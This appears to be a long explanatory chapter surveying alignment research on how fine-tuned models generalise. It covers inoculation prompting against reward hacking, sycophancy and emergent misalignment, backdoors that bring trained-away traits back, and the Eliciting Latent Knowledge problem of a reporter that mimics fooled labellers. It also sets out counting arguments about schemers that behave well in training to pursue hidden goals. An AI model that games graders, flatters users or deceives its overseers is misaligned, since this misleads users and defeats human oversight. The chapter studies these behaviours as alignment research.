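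Training only the last layers may also reduce generalisation that the developer wants. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Training only the last layers again gave the shallower slopes. A method that reduces all generalisation will therefore look good in an experiment that measures only unwanted generalisation.

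The results differed for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever the user believes. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to endorse users' mistakes about law or medicine, then tested them on subjects such as finance and sport. The rates of sycophancy on trained and untrained subjects were nearly equal, whichever layers were trained. The line also predicted left-out models much better, with a median R² of 0.94. In effect, the models had learned to agree with the user whatever the subject. The form of the examples may have helped the behaviour generalise. In the paper's printed samples, the user gives a name and states a belief, and the answer begins by agreeing. If the test questions follow the same pattern, a question about finance looks more like the training data than a question about skateboards does after training on medicine.

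### The prompt used in training

Behaviour can spread from one prompt to another as well as from one subject to another. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recount a case in which OpenAI rewarded a model for metaphors about creatures when its system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) asked for a nerdy character. The model then began to mention goblins in conversations where nobody had asked for a nerdy character.

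Zhao and colleagues reproduced this on purpose. They fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. They used 15 different system prompts for each behaviour, giving 120 fine-tuned models, and tested each model under the other prompts as well. They call a behaviour narrow if it is much more common under the training prompt than under others. In one later run, for example, a model trained as "a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4 per cent on average under others, a narrowness of only 16.6 percentage points.

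The researchers propose that a model has a default persona, the character it shows without a system prompt, which also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that produces something close to the default changes this shared part, so the behaviour spreads. Training under an odd prompt mostly changes what the model does under that prompt. To test this, they ran the models, before any fine-tuning, on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and averaged the numbers inside the network at the last word before the answer. The further a prompt's average was from the default's, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. That is enough to rank prompts roughly but not to predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

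They also changed the distance directly by training a model, before the main training, to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. This greatly reduced the distance, and the narrowness of reward hacking learned afterwards fell from 18.5 points to −0.1. A control that matched two unrelated prompts to each other left the mentor's distance almost unchanged, yet the narrowness of sycophancy fell by nine points and that of reward hacking rose by seven. The larger effects exceed these changes, but changes of a few points mean little.

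Earlier fine-tuning also changed the effect of later fine-tuning. A model first trained to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then trained to be sycophantic under some other prompt, generalised the sycophancy more widely than a model without the goblin stage. Its narrowness was 7.4 points instead of 20.7. Maze agents keep an old goal if later training does not work against it, but here the earlier training changed how widely an unrelated behaviour generalised.

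If changes to the default persona cause the spread, a developer can try to hold that persona still. Zhao and colleagues added a second term to the usual loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right].$$

The new term compares the original model $f_0$ with the model in training $f_\theta$, both given the user's message $x$ under the default prompt $s_0$. It is zero if every possible answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The model can change freely under the training prompt but is penalised for any change under the default one. With this penalty, goblins appeared in 61.0 per cent of answers under the training prompt and only 4.5 per cent under the other prompts, although the penalty was applied to only one of those.

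### Asking for the behaviour nobody wants

A developer can also use the training prompt to request the behaviour they want to avoid. Two teams independently had this idea at about the same time and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. The developer leaves the answers in the training data unchanged but adds an instruction that asks for their undesirable feature, then removes the instruction after training.

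In the simplest demonstration, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model then answers other questions in Spanish and capitals too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training answers were the same each time, so the one sentence in the prompt determined which habit the model kept.

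In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on harmful habits. In one experiment they trained Qwen-2-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on short programming problems. Each problem came with one test case, and each training answer cheated by returning the value the test expected. They then gave the model new problems and ran each of its programs on the visible test and two hidden ones. A correct program passes all three tests, while a reward hack passes only the visible one.

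The inoculation prompts told the model to write code that worked only on the given test. A model trained with them cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same answers without them. Under two of the four prompts, it did better than before training, although it had been trained only on examples of cheating. Wichers and colleagues think it could still learn from those examples how to follow instructions and write valid code. Four prompts about other things, such as avoiding the programming language C#, worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts was not enough by itself. Keeping the original training prompts and asking for a general solution at test time also helped less than any of the inoculation prompts.

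The restaurant experiment reproduces in text the problem of spurious features in images. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to score reviews from 0 to 4, using a training set in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews had the opposite pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. One of the six inoculation prompts added during training read "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed data, and even the worst was clearly better than a warning added only at test time. Prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than those that named ambiance.

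For the digits and photographs, a designer had to supply new pictures to show which feature mattered. Here a sentence largely served the same purpose, because the model had already learned what "ambiance" means in pretraining, but someone still had to notice that ambiance was a factor.

The method also works on the kind of broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues found. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and on reward hacking, and put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example. Broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the models still wrote insecure code or cheated without the prompt. A control prompt that resembled one of the successful ones, but did not mention errors in the code, did not have this effect.

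A third dataset contained only unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too made a model somewhat misaligned. The same "malicious, evil" prompt reduced the misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associated these tastes with ill intent. If so, a developer who checked the data for malice would have found none and would have had no reason to choose that prompt.

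### Choosing a prompt in advance

Wichers and colleagues propose a cheap way to choose. Before any training, try each candidate prompt on the original model and see how often it produces the unwanted behaviour. The prompts that produce it most should protect best. They compared the two across all the prompts they had tried:

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring reviews by ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
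| Hostile replies to Reddit posts | Qwen-2-7B | 0.69 |
| Cheating on programming tests | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers in mathematics | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |

These comparisons included some neutral and irrelevant prompts, which neither produce the behaviour nor protect against it. Part of the correlation therefore shows only that the prompt must be relevant to the behaviour. Even among relevant prompts, small differences can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy in the mathematics task, but the effect mostly vanished when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes.

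The rule failed altogether for Qwen-2-7B on the programming problems. None of the prompts made the original model cheat, yet they still protected it from learning to cheat. Wichers and colleagues attribute the failure to the model having had little practice in following instructions. It may have learned to follow the prompt during the same training that would otherwise have taught it to cheat, in which case a test on the original model comes too early.

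### Why it works, in a few steps

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the prompt already makes Spanish answers likely, training on them should change the model little.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, turn this into a short derivation, which they call "explaining away". They start from training with a reward, where the model also pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of the answer $y$ to the message $x$, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

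$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

So training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward. Usually the reward reflects several properties at once. If they are independent, and $c_i$ is a score for how well the answer shows property $i$, the factor splits into one piece for each:

$$\log \pi_*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_i \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log c_i(x,y) + \text{constant}.$$

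A prompt that asks for an unwanted property $u$ raises the log-probability of answers that show $u$ by roughly $\lambda \log c_u$, for some $\lambda$. Training towards the same answers then only has to supply the rest of the increase, and if $\lambda = 1/\beta$, the model has nothing left to learn about $u$. When the developer removes the prompt, the increase it produced disappears too.

For example, suppose the training data would make correct answers eight times as likely relative to wrong ones, and flattering answers four times as likely relative to blunt ones. If the prompt already makes flattery four times as likely, the model has only the factor of eight for correctness left to learn. If the prompt only doubles the likelihood of flattery, the model also has a factor of two for flattery left to learn. If the prompt makes flattery eight times as likely, the finished model will be half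 as likely to flatter as it was originally.

Wichers and colleagues have a similar formula for rates:

$$\text{final rate} = \text{original rate} + k \times (\text{rate in the data} - \text{rate under the prompt}).$$

$k$ is the share of the change that carries over when the prompt is removed. Suppose a model flatters in 10 per cent of its answers, the training answers do so 90 per cent of the time, and the prompt raises the original model's rate to 70 per cent. Training with the prompt then adds 20 percentage points. With $k = 1$, all 20 carry over, and the model flatters in 30 per cent of its answers without the prompt, instead of 90. In a test on eight traits, $k$ was usually close to 1.

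Both versions assume that a prompt can elicit one property without eliciting others. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers, and a prompt for brevity removed almost all the brevity while keeping most of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt for playfulness also removed the empathy, because the model's playful answers already tended to be empathetic.

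The derivation also needs the target answers to stay the same when the prompt changes. They do when a developer trains on a fixed set of answers, as both 2025 papers did. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, and a prompt that asks for cheating may lead it to cheat more often and collect the reward for it. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on programming problems with a grader that accepted any solution whose self-written test ran without an error. They tested each finished model under four prompts, which account for the ranges here:

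| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37–43% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 43–45% | 42–55% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 38–40% | 23–45% |
| With a penalty for changes under the default prompt | 43–45% | 0–0.2% |

Accuracy varied by several points between runs of the same method, so the differences in the first column are only modest. The differences in the second column are much clearer, and inoculation did badly there. The penalty also didn't require anyone to describe the cheating beforehand. However, these results cover only one small model and one kind of exploit. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning on a production system at Anthropic. The two results are compatible because a model can keep cheating at programming without the cheating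 spreading to everything else.

### Behaviour that comes back

An inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted behaviour but show it only in response to certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that a short prompt about how the model writes code could still bring out broad misalignment, even though the prompt had not appeared in training and contained no malicious request. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked, inoculation made the model more likely to comply when a user asked it to misbehave. They also saw early signs that protection weakens with longer training.

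Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, looked for "surprising backdoors", prompts that bring back the behaviour without requesting it. After inoculation with a prompt about malice, the behaviour could return even under the prompt "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". It could also return under a prompt with the same sentence structure and different adjectives, or one that mentioned evil in a harmless remark. A developer who tested the model only under its normal prompt would conclude that the problem was gone.

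Their remedy replaces the prompt with a LoRA adapter, the small set of corrections used in low-rank training:

1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Throw the first adapter away and keep the second.

During step 2 the frozen adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. The reasoning is the same as for an inoculation prompt, but a user can't switch the trait back on by typing an adapter into a conversation. The method also works when a prompt can't produce the behaviour. In one test the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that the original model could not use. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model learning the cipher. With the adapters,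 the model learned some French and did not reliably learn the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training.

Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine set-ups, each with one trait that should spread and one that shouldn't. This guards against the weakness in the experiments on layers, because a method that stops everything from spreading will also lose the wanted trait. The method that did worst overall was a penalty for departing from the original model on neutral text, similar to the one Zhao and colleagues used.

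The basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits and produced no surprising backdoors in the three set-ups where the team looked for them. An automated search for harmful prompts also found nothing beyond what the original model already did. But the adapter weakened the wanted trait more than inoculation prompting did. A more elaborate version, which lets training turn the frozen adapter up or down, kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning, but some backdoors returned. Riché and colleagues do not claim to know how large the improvement is, because the averages have wide margins of error.

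An adapter also can't help with a trait nobody has thought of, because the developer needs examples of the trait for step 1. The developer of the model that learned malice from recorder solos would have had to discover the malice before using an adapter against it.

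## A model trained to answer questions truthfully

In most of the cases so far, one well-chosen label could have helped decide between the intended rule and its rival. The designer could label a 0 joined to a truck, or move the coin to a new place. That only works if the labeller gets the new input right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a system where the inputs that would separate the two rules are the ones that fool the labeller.

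The system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main part, the predictor, takes the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A search program tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have only the video to go by. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake gets the same rating as a plan that keeps it safe. (The robot arm that placed itself between the camera and its target had found a plan of this kind.)

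The predictor's calculations must somehow reflect the swap, or the predictor could not reliably forecast what the camera shows once the picture is false. To extract that information, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The simplest approach is to train the reporter on scenes that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy. The designer hopes that the reporter will also answer truthfully about scenes that people can't judge.

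### Two reporters that agree in training

At least two rules fit such data. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the terms people use. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and works out whether it counts as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to calculate what a person who saw them would conclude.

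Suppose a robber can hang a screen in front of the camera, with a picture of the diamond on it:

| What happens | Predicted video | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| The robber hangs a crooked screen and takes the diamond | Diamond, with the edge of the screen showing | no | no | no |
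| The robber hangs a perfect screen and takes the diamond | Diamond | yes (wrong) | no | yes |

The first three rows can go into the training data, and both reporters answer them correctly. The fourth row separates them, like the input 100 in the eight-input example. Here, though, the designer can describe the distinguishing input in advance but can't use it, because a person who saw that video would label it "yes", which fits the simulator and rules out the translator. A learner that queries its user about ambiguous inputs would ask about this scene, and the user's answer would lead it to reject the intended rule.

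### Labels that contain the labeller's mistakes

The designer may try to exclude the fourth kind of scene from the training data but miss a few. Suppose a person labels 10,000 scenes and a perfect screen fools them in ten. The simulator predicts all 10,000 labels, while the translator gets ten wrong. With an error rate of one in 1,000, encoding the corrections to the translator's predictions takes about 0.0114 bits per label, or 114 bits in all. An ideal learner will therefore choose the translator only if its description is at least 114 bits shorter than the simulator's. With a million labels and the same error rate, it would have to be 11,400 bits shorter, so more labels from the same person favour the simulator further.

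Only predictable mistakes have this effect. If the labeller sometimes presses the wrong key, the simulator can't predict when, so these mistakes favour neither reporter. A perfect screen fools people every time, so the simulator can learn to give the same wrong answer they do.

Yudkowsky has argued that the best possible predictor of the labels will always take account of the person who produced them. Christiano and colleagues report that some people see this as the main obstacle, but are more hopeful themselves. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, which makes small quirks in the labels harmless. A second model could point out ways the labeller might be wrong, and the designer could drop the label if this left the labeller unsure. The designer could also look for the few training examples that most influence the reporter's answers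 about doubtful scenes, then discard them or relabel them more carefully.

The more labels the reporter needs, the lower their error rate must be. If 10,000 labels are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is acceptable. If it needs a billion, the designer may need fewer than one mistake in a billion, though the search for influential examples might find the mistakes without anyone checking every label. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters only do equally well in training, so the inductive bias determines which one is learned.

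### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues evaluate training methods through a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible world in which the method produces a bad reporter. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to defeat the method.

An obvious proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the camera shows. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100. This reporter fits the operator's labels as well as the translator does, but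 it still fails when the vault's AI uses a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

The other proposals add a penalty to the training loss. The simulator must contain a model of how people reason about vaults, whereas the translator needs only a sort of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. However, the length of the dictionary depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of a few kinds of object that move or flicker. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, while the simulator needs only the people's rules of thumb. As the objects are made of more cells, the translator's description grows in proportion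 and the simulator's grows more slowly, until the simulator is shorter.

The simulator may also be easy to learn because a predictor that has learned to predict scenes with people in them already contains a model of people, which the reporter can reuse. A language model is an extreme case because most of its training consisted of predicting what people write.

A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for every question, whereas the translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. The breaker imagines a predictor with 10¹³ variables, where even looking things up is slow, while simulating a person's reasoning takes the same time however large the predictor is, if the reasoning is easy. Christiano and colleagues think this counterexample leaves more hope than the earlier ones, because the training data could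 include scenes that take a lot of reasoning to understand. It is hard to find scenes that slow the simulator down but that the translator can still get right. For example, neither might be able to answer a question about an encrypted message.

They also consider rewarding the reporter for using only the early steps of the predictor's calculation. Suppose the robber's screen rips an hour after the theft. The translator can say "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait for the rip. In the breaker's reply, a careful robber puts up the screen first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the screen is up, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either what people will believe or what will happen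 to the diamond therefore says that the diamond is safe. It answers sooner than the translator, but it is wrong when the robber steals the diamond undetected, which is the case that matters.

The most ingenious check compares answers across many scenes. Suppose the vault's software sometimes takes an innocuous-looking action, X. After X, there is a 49 per cent chance of tampering that makes the diamond look safe and a 1 per cent chance that the vault stops the robber, but people don't understand X and think both chances are 1 per cent. The diamond will look safe in about half of the predicted videos. For each of these, the simulator assigns equal probability to the two explanations, so overall it gives 25 per cent to tampering and 25 per cent to a safe diamond, and it almost never reports both together. The translator gives 49 and 1 per cent, and the two events are uncorrelated. A person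 who doesn't know the true figures could still notice that the simulator's two answers exclude each other suspiciously often, and penalise that pattern.

A bad reporter could start from the simulator's answers and adjust them until the pattern disappears. This may not be easier than answering truthfully, and Christiano and colleagues admit that their case against the check is far from conclusive.

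They demand so much because they want a method that still works when the system is far more capable than its designers. But a designer with a particular network needs to know which reporter that network is likely to learn, and a list of possible worlds does not show this. Christiano himself estimated that there is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that some method works in every case.

### The theorem of 2026

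*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from June 2026, formalises the problem using causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables affect which. In the vault example, $Y$ is whether the diamond is there, $D$ is the reporter's answer, $E$ is the evaluator's best guess about $Y$, and $U$ is the reward, which is 1 if $D$ matches $E$ and 0 otherwise. The arrows into $D$ show what information the reporter receives. No arrow runs directly from $Y$ to $U$, because the people giving the reward cannot see $Y$.

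The paper defines honesty by the reporter's own model of the world. If $o$ is what the reporter observes and $\Pr_A$ gives the probabilities in its model, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \ \geq\ \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every other answer } \hat{y}.$$

An honest answer can be false. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time is honest when he repeats their call, even when they are wrong. If a reporter is capable enough and has enough information to determine the truth, the honest answer is also the true one.

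A distribution is a particular set of probabilities for the variables, and training covers only some of the possible ones. The paper calls a reporter robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on every one of them. The main theorem has three conditions:

1. The training reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions, but does on at least one other distribution.
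3. The training method is indifferent between all reporters that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

Under these conditions, training may produce a reporter that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

The proof compares two possible goals, "give the answer most likely to be true" and "give the answer the evaluator would give". The evaluator is always right on the training distributions, so the same behaviour is best for both goals there. A reporter that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, and an indifferent method may produce it. This reporter goes wrong on the distribution where the evaluator does.

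The conclusion depends mostly on the third condition, indifference, which means that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either reporter. The theorem therefore assumes that the developers can't rely on the inductive bias, and concludes that they can't rely on the result. The argument is the same as for "go by A" and "go by B", although the diagrams show more clearly what "honest" means and where the evaluator's ignorance enters the argument. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish this, because a method could use only such feedback and still have a dependable bias towards honesty.

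A companion theorem about mistaken labels is stronger. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable reporter is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the reporter observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. An honest reporter would lose reward on those questions. But real training stops short of the highest possible reward. If the mistakes are rare enough, an honest reporter loses very little, and an inductive bias towards honesty could outweigh the loss.

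The paper assumes that the reporter and the developers use the same variables. This excludes the problem Christiano and colleagues focused on most, a predictor whose variables don't correspond to anything people have words for. The paper also considers only questions about a variable's value, each answered with a single best guess. The companion theorem also assumes that the answers affect only the reward, which is doubtful for a vault whose owners act on the answers.

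These results leave a designer several options. The designer could look for a training method that favours honest reporters, as the penalty on computing time was meant to do. Developers may learn to get feedback from inside the network instead of judging it by its answers alone. Better instruments can also let the evaluator check something that was hidden. For example, astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and saw it. A designer may also settle for a reporter that is very probably honest, since the theorem rules out only certainty.

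### Whether the argument proves too much

People have objected that arguments of this kind would also prove ordinary learning impossible. The objection came up in the online discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, a post about whether a machine could extend people's concepts from easy cases to hard ones. A commenter proposed a general disproof based on two situations with the same labelled easy cases but different correct answers for some hard case. No learner can be right in both, so a safe one must decline to answer. Someone replied that the same reasoning applies to photographs of cats and dogs. The labeller might always have had some other distinction in mind, yet in practice classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs.

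The objection is correct but limited. The existence of a human simulator that fits the data is not evidence that training will find it, because what training finds depends on the learner's inductive bias.

But the objection overlooks two differences between the vault and the cats and dogs. First, the vault's rival rule is the process that actually produced the labels, rather than a contrived classifier like "cats, except on Tuesdays". It therefore fits every dataset that people label, and it fits better than the truthful rule whenever they make a mistake. Second, people can tell when a cat classifier fails by looking at the cat, and researchers have had decades to discard networks whose biases were bad for photographs. If a network's bias favoured the human simulator, its answers would look right to everyone who checked them.

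One participant in the discussion suggested a guarantee that the learner gets some percentage of the remaining cases right, and considered this much stronger than the one being discussed. Such a guarantee would be enough for sorting photographs. But in the vault, a reporter that is right about 99 per cent of hard scenes may still be useless, because the search for plans favours those that score well and could settle on one that leads to a scene in the other 1 per cent.

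The reply added that people learn one another's concepts from very few examples and can tell when someone else has understood. This is true, but people usually check understanding with questions whose answers they know, and they are dealing with another human mind.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Findings conflict on whether language models trained on easy questions do well on hard ones, even when only accuracy is measured. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that some researchers found training on easy data almost as good as training on hard data, while others got better and more consistent results from hard data. It criticises much of the earlier work for dividing questions only into "easy" and "hard", and instead estimates each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models.

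A high score on hard questions would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show whether a model reports its own best information or simulates an expert. Experimenters can only mark questions whose answers somebody knows, and both kinds of model score equally well on those.

Other researchers use truth probes, which are small classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones using the numbers inside a language model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements worked well on other simple facts but poorly on harder factual tasks, under each of five kinds of prompt. A probe trained directly on one of the harder tasks separated true from false almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 1.0. The model's internal numbers therefore did contain the answers to that task, but the rule learned from simple statements could not be used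 to extract them. On another task, which involved counting within a list of five cities, a probe trained on the task itself reached only about 0.8, and shortening the list to three cities made little difference.

These failures show that a model can represent "true" differently for easy and hard statements. They don't show that the probes had learned what a person would believe, because a probe can fail on hard statements for many other reasons, such as relying on a feature that only simple sentences share.

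The experiments closest to the vault are by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested unsupervised methods, which use no outside labels, and methods that train a model on easy tasks to make it truthful on harder ones. Both had done well in earlier work, but Canavan and colleagues argue that the earlier datasets were too easy, because they often had balanced training sets, included only questions to which the model could give a well-defined answer, and contained no feature more prominent than truth. They built datasets that lacked each of these advantages, and no method did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

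The challenge with a more prominent feature resembles the pictures that joined digits to photographs, with truth corresponding to the photograph and the more prominent feature to the digit. For a model trained on human writing, what a person would believe could well be such a feature, though these results alone don't show that it is. Canavan and colleagues also tried ensembles and combinations of the two kinds of method, but these recovered only part of the lost performance.

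## Counting the goals a trained AI might have

Christiano and colleagues described one bad reporter that fits the training data and asked what would stop training from producing it. Another argument is that training will probably produce a goal the designer didn't intend, because many goals would lead a capable AI to behave well in training and hardly any of them are the intended one. Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts in *Magical Categories* suggests similar reasoning, though he used it to show how much depends on inductive bias.

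### How a model with the wrong goal can pass every test

In the talk transcript *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra in which a child inherits a large company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates are saints, who want to help. Some are sycophants, who want the child to be pleased with the results. Others are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes and will say whatever gets them the job, so a good enough schemer gives the same interview answers as a saint.

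Deceptive alignment is Hubinger's term for a model that resembles the schemer. It understands that it is in training, has some goal of its own, and behaves well so that it can pursue that goal later. This differs from CoinRun, where the designer could expose the unintended goal by moving the coin. Hubinger assumes that designers have already dealt with all such cases, and that the training tasks are so varied that a model can succeed only if it fully understands what the designers want. Three kinds of model still pass, and he names them after people who follow the Bible:

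- Jesus Christ wants exactly what God wants. The corresponding model has the intended goal built in.
- Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says. The corresponding model has a goal that points to its own understanding of what the designers want.
- Blaise Pascal obeys because he expects punishment otherwise. The corresponding model cares about something else and behaves well as a means to it.

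Hubinger then counts them. There is one Christ, and there are a few Luthers because there are several equivalent Bibles to point to. There are a huge number of Pascals because a Pascal can care about anything, as long as he cares about it over the long term.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* puts the argument into steps:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward.
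2. A schemer can get a high reward with a very wide range of goals, as long as they concern what happens after the training episode ends.
3. So more of the possible models that get a high reward are schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will select a schemer.

Carlsmith sets out this "strict" version without endorsing it. He prefers a "hazy" one, in which there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that the hazy version is "not especially principled". Both versions also depend on scheming being a good strategy, which requires that behaving well now will preserve the model's goal through training and help the model achieve it afterwards.

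### The same count applied to arithmetic

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They use an experiment in which a network learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data perfectly. Nearly all of these functions would get only about one in 20,000 of the unseen sums right, yet the trained network generalised to new sums.

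The count also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can express more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better. Networks can also learn the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training data but do badly on validation data. These networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing would get 50. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5 per cent, and the good and bad solutions were often close together in weight space.

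Belrose and Pope object that the counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Listing only "the AI schemes" and "the AI doesn't scheme" gives scheming a probability of 50 per cent, while listing every possible goal gives it nearly 100. The no-free-lunch theorem relies on the same equal weighting. Without the principle, Belrose and Pope see little reason to expect schemers, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

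Carlsmith answered with an example in which Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all you know, the sensible guess is that he ate Chinese food. Suppose you then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. He clearly has tastes of his own, but you still don't know what he likes to eat. In the same way, the addition network shows that training has a strong bias, but not which goals that bias favours.

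This is a good reply to the claim that networks' success at generalising makes scheming very unlikely, but it is a weaker defence of counting goals. Counting restaurants is useful because a cuisine with more customers tends to have more restaurants. Nobody has shown that training tends to produce the kinds of goal with the longest lists, and the length of each list depends on how finely one divides up goals.

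Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to the creationist argument that proteins could not have arisen by chance because hardly any of the possible amino acid sequences make a working protein. The usual answer is that natural selection doesn't draw sequences at random, and training doesn't draw models at random either. But selection explains only why the surviving proteins work. A schemer performs as well in training as a model with the intended goals, so the comparison doesn't help to decide which of them training is more likely to produce.

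### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that he had never meant to count functions, and he used a set of points on a straight line to show why that would be a mistake. Many different programs draw the same line, including the simplest one followed by any amount of code that does nothing. He said that someone who counts functions would wrongly treat all these programs as only one way to learn the line, compare that with the countless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere, and conclude that a learner will memorise.

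Suppose every program is a string of 100 bits. If a rule needs 20 of them, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ strings implement it. A rule that needs 50 bits has 2⁵⁰ strings, about a billion times fewer. Counting strings therefore amounts to a prior that halves a rule's weight for every extra bit the rule needs.

Under this weighting, the addition network should generalise. A program that stores the 992 training answers needs about 14.3 bits for each, or roughly 14,200 bits in all. Its outputs on the other pairs can be anything, but that freedom doesn't make up for the length the stored answers add. A program that adds numbers can be far shorter.

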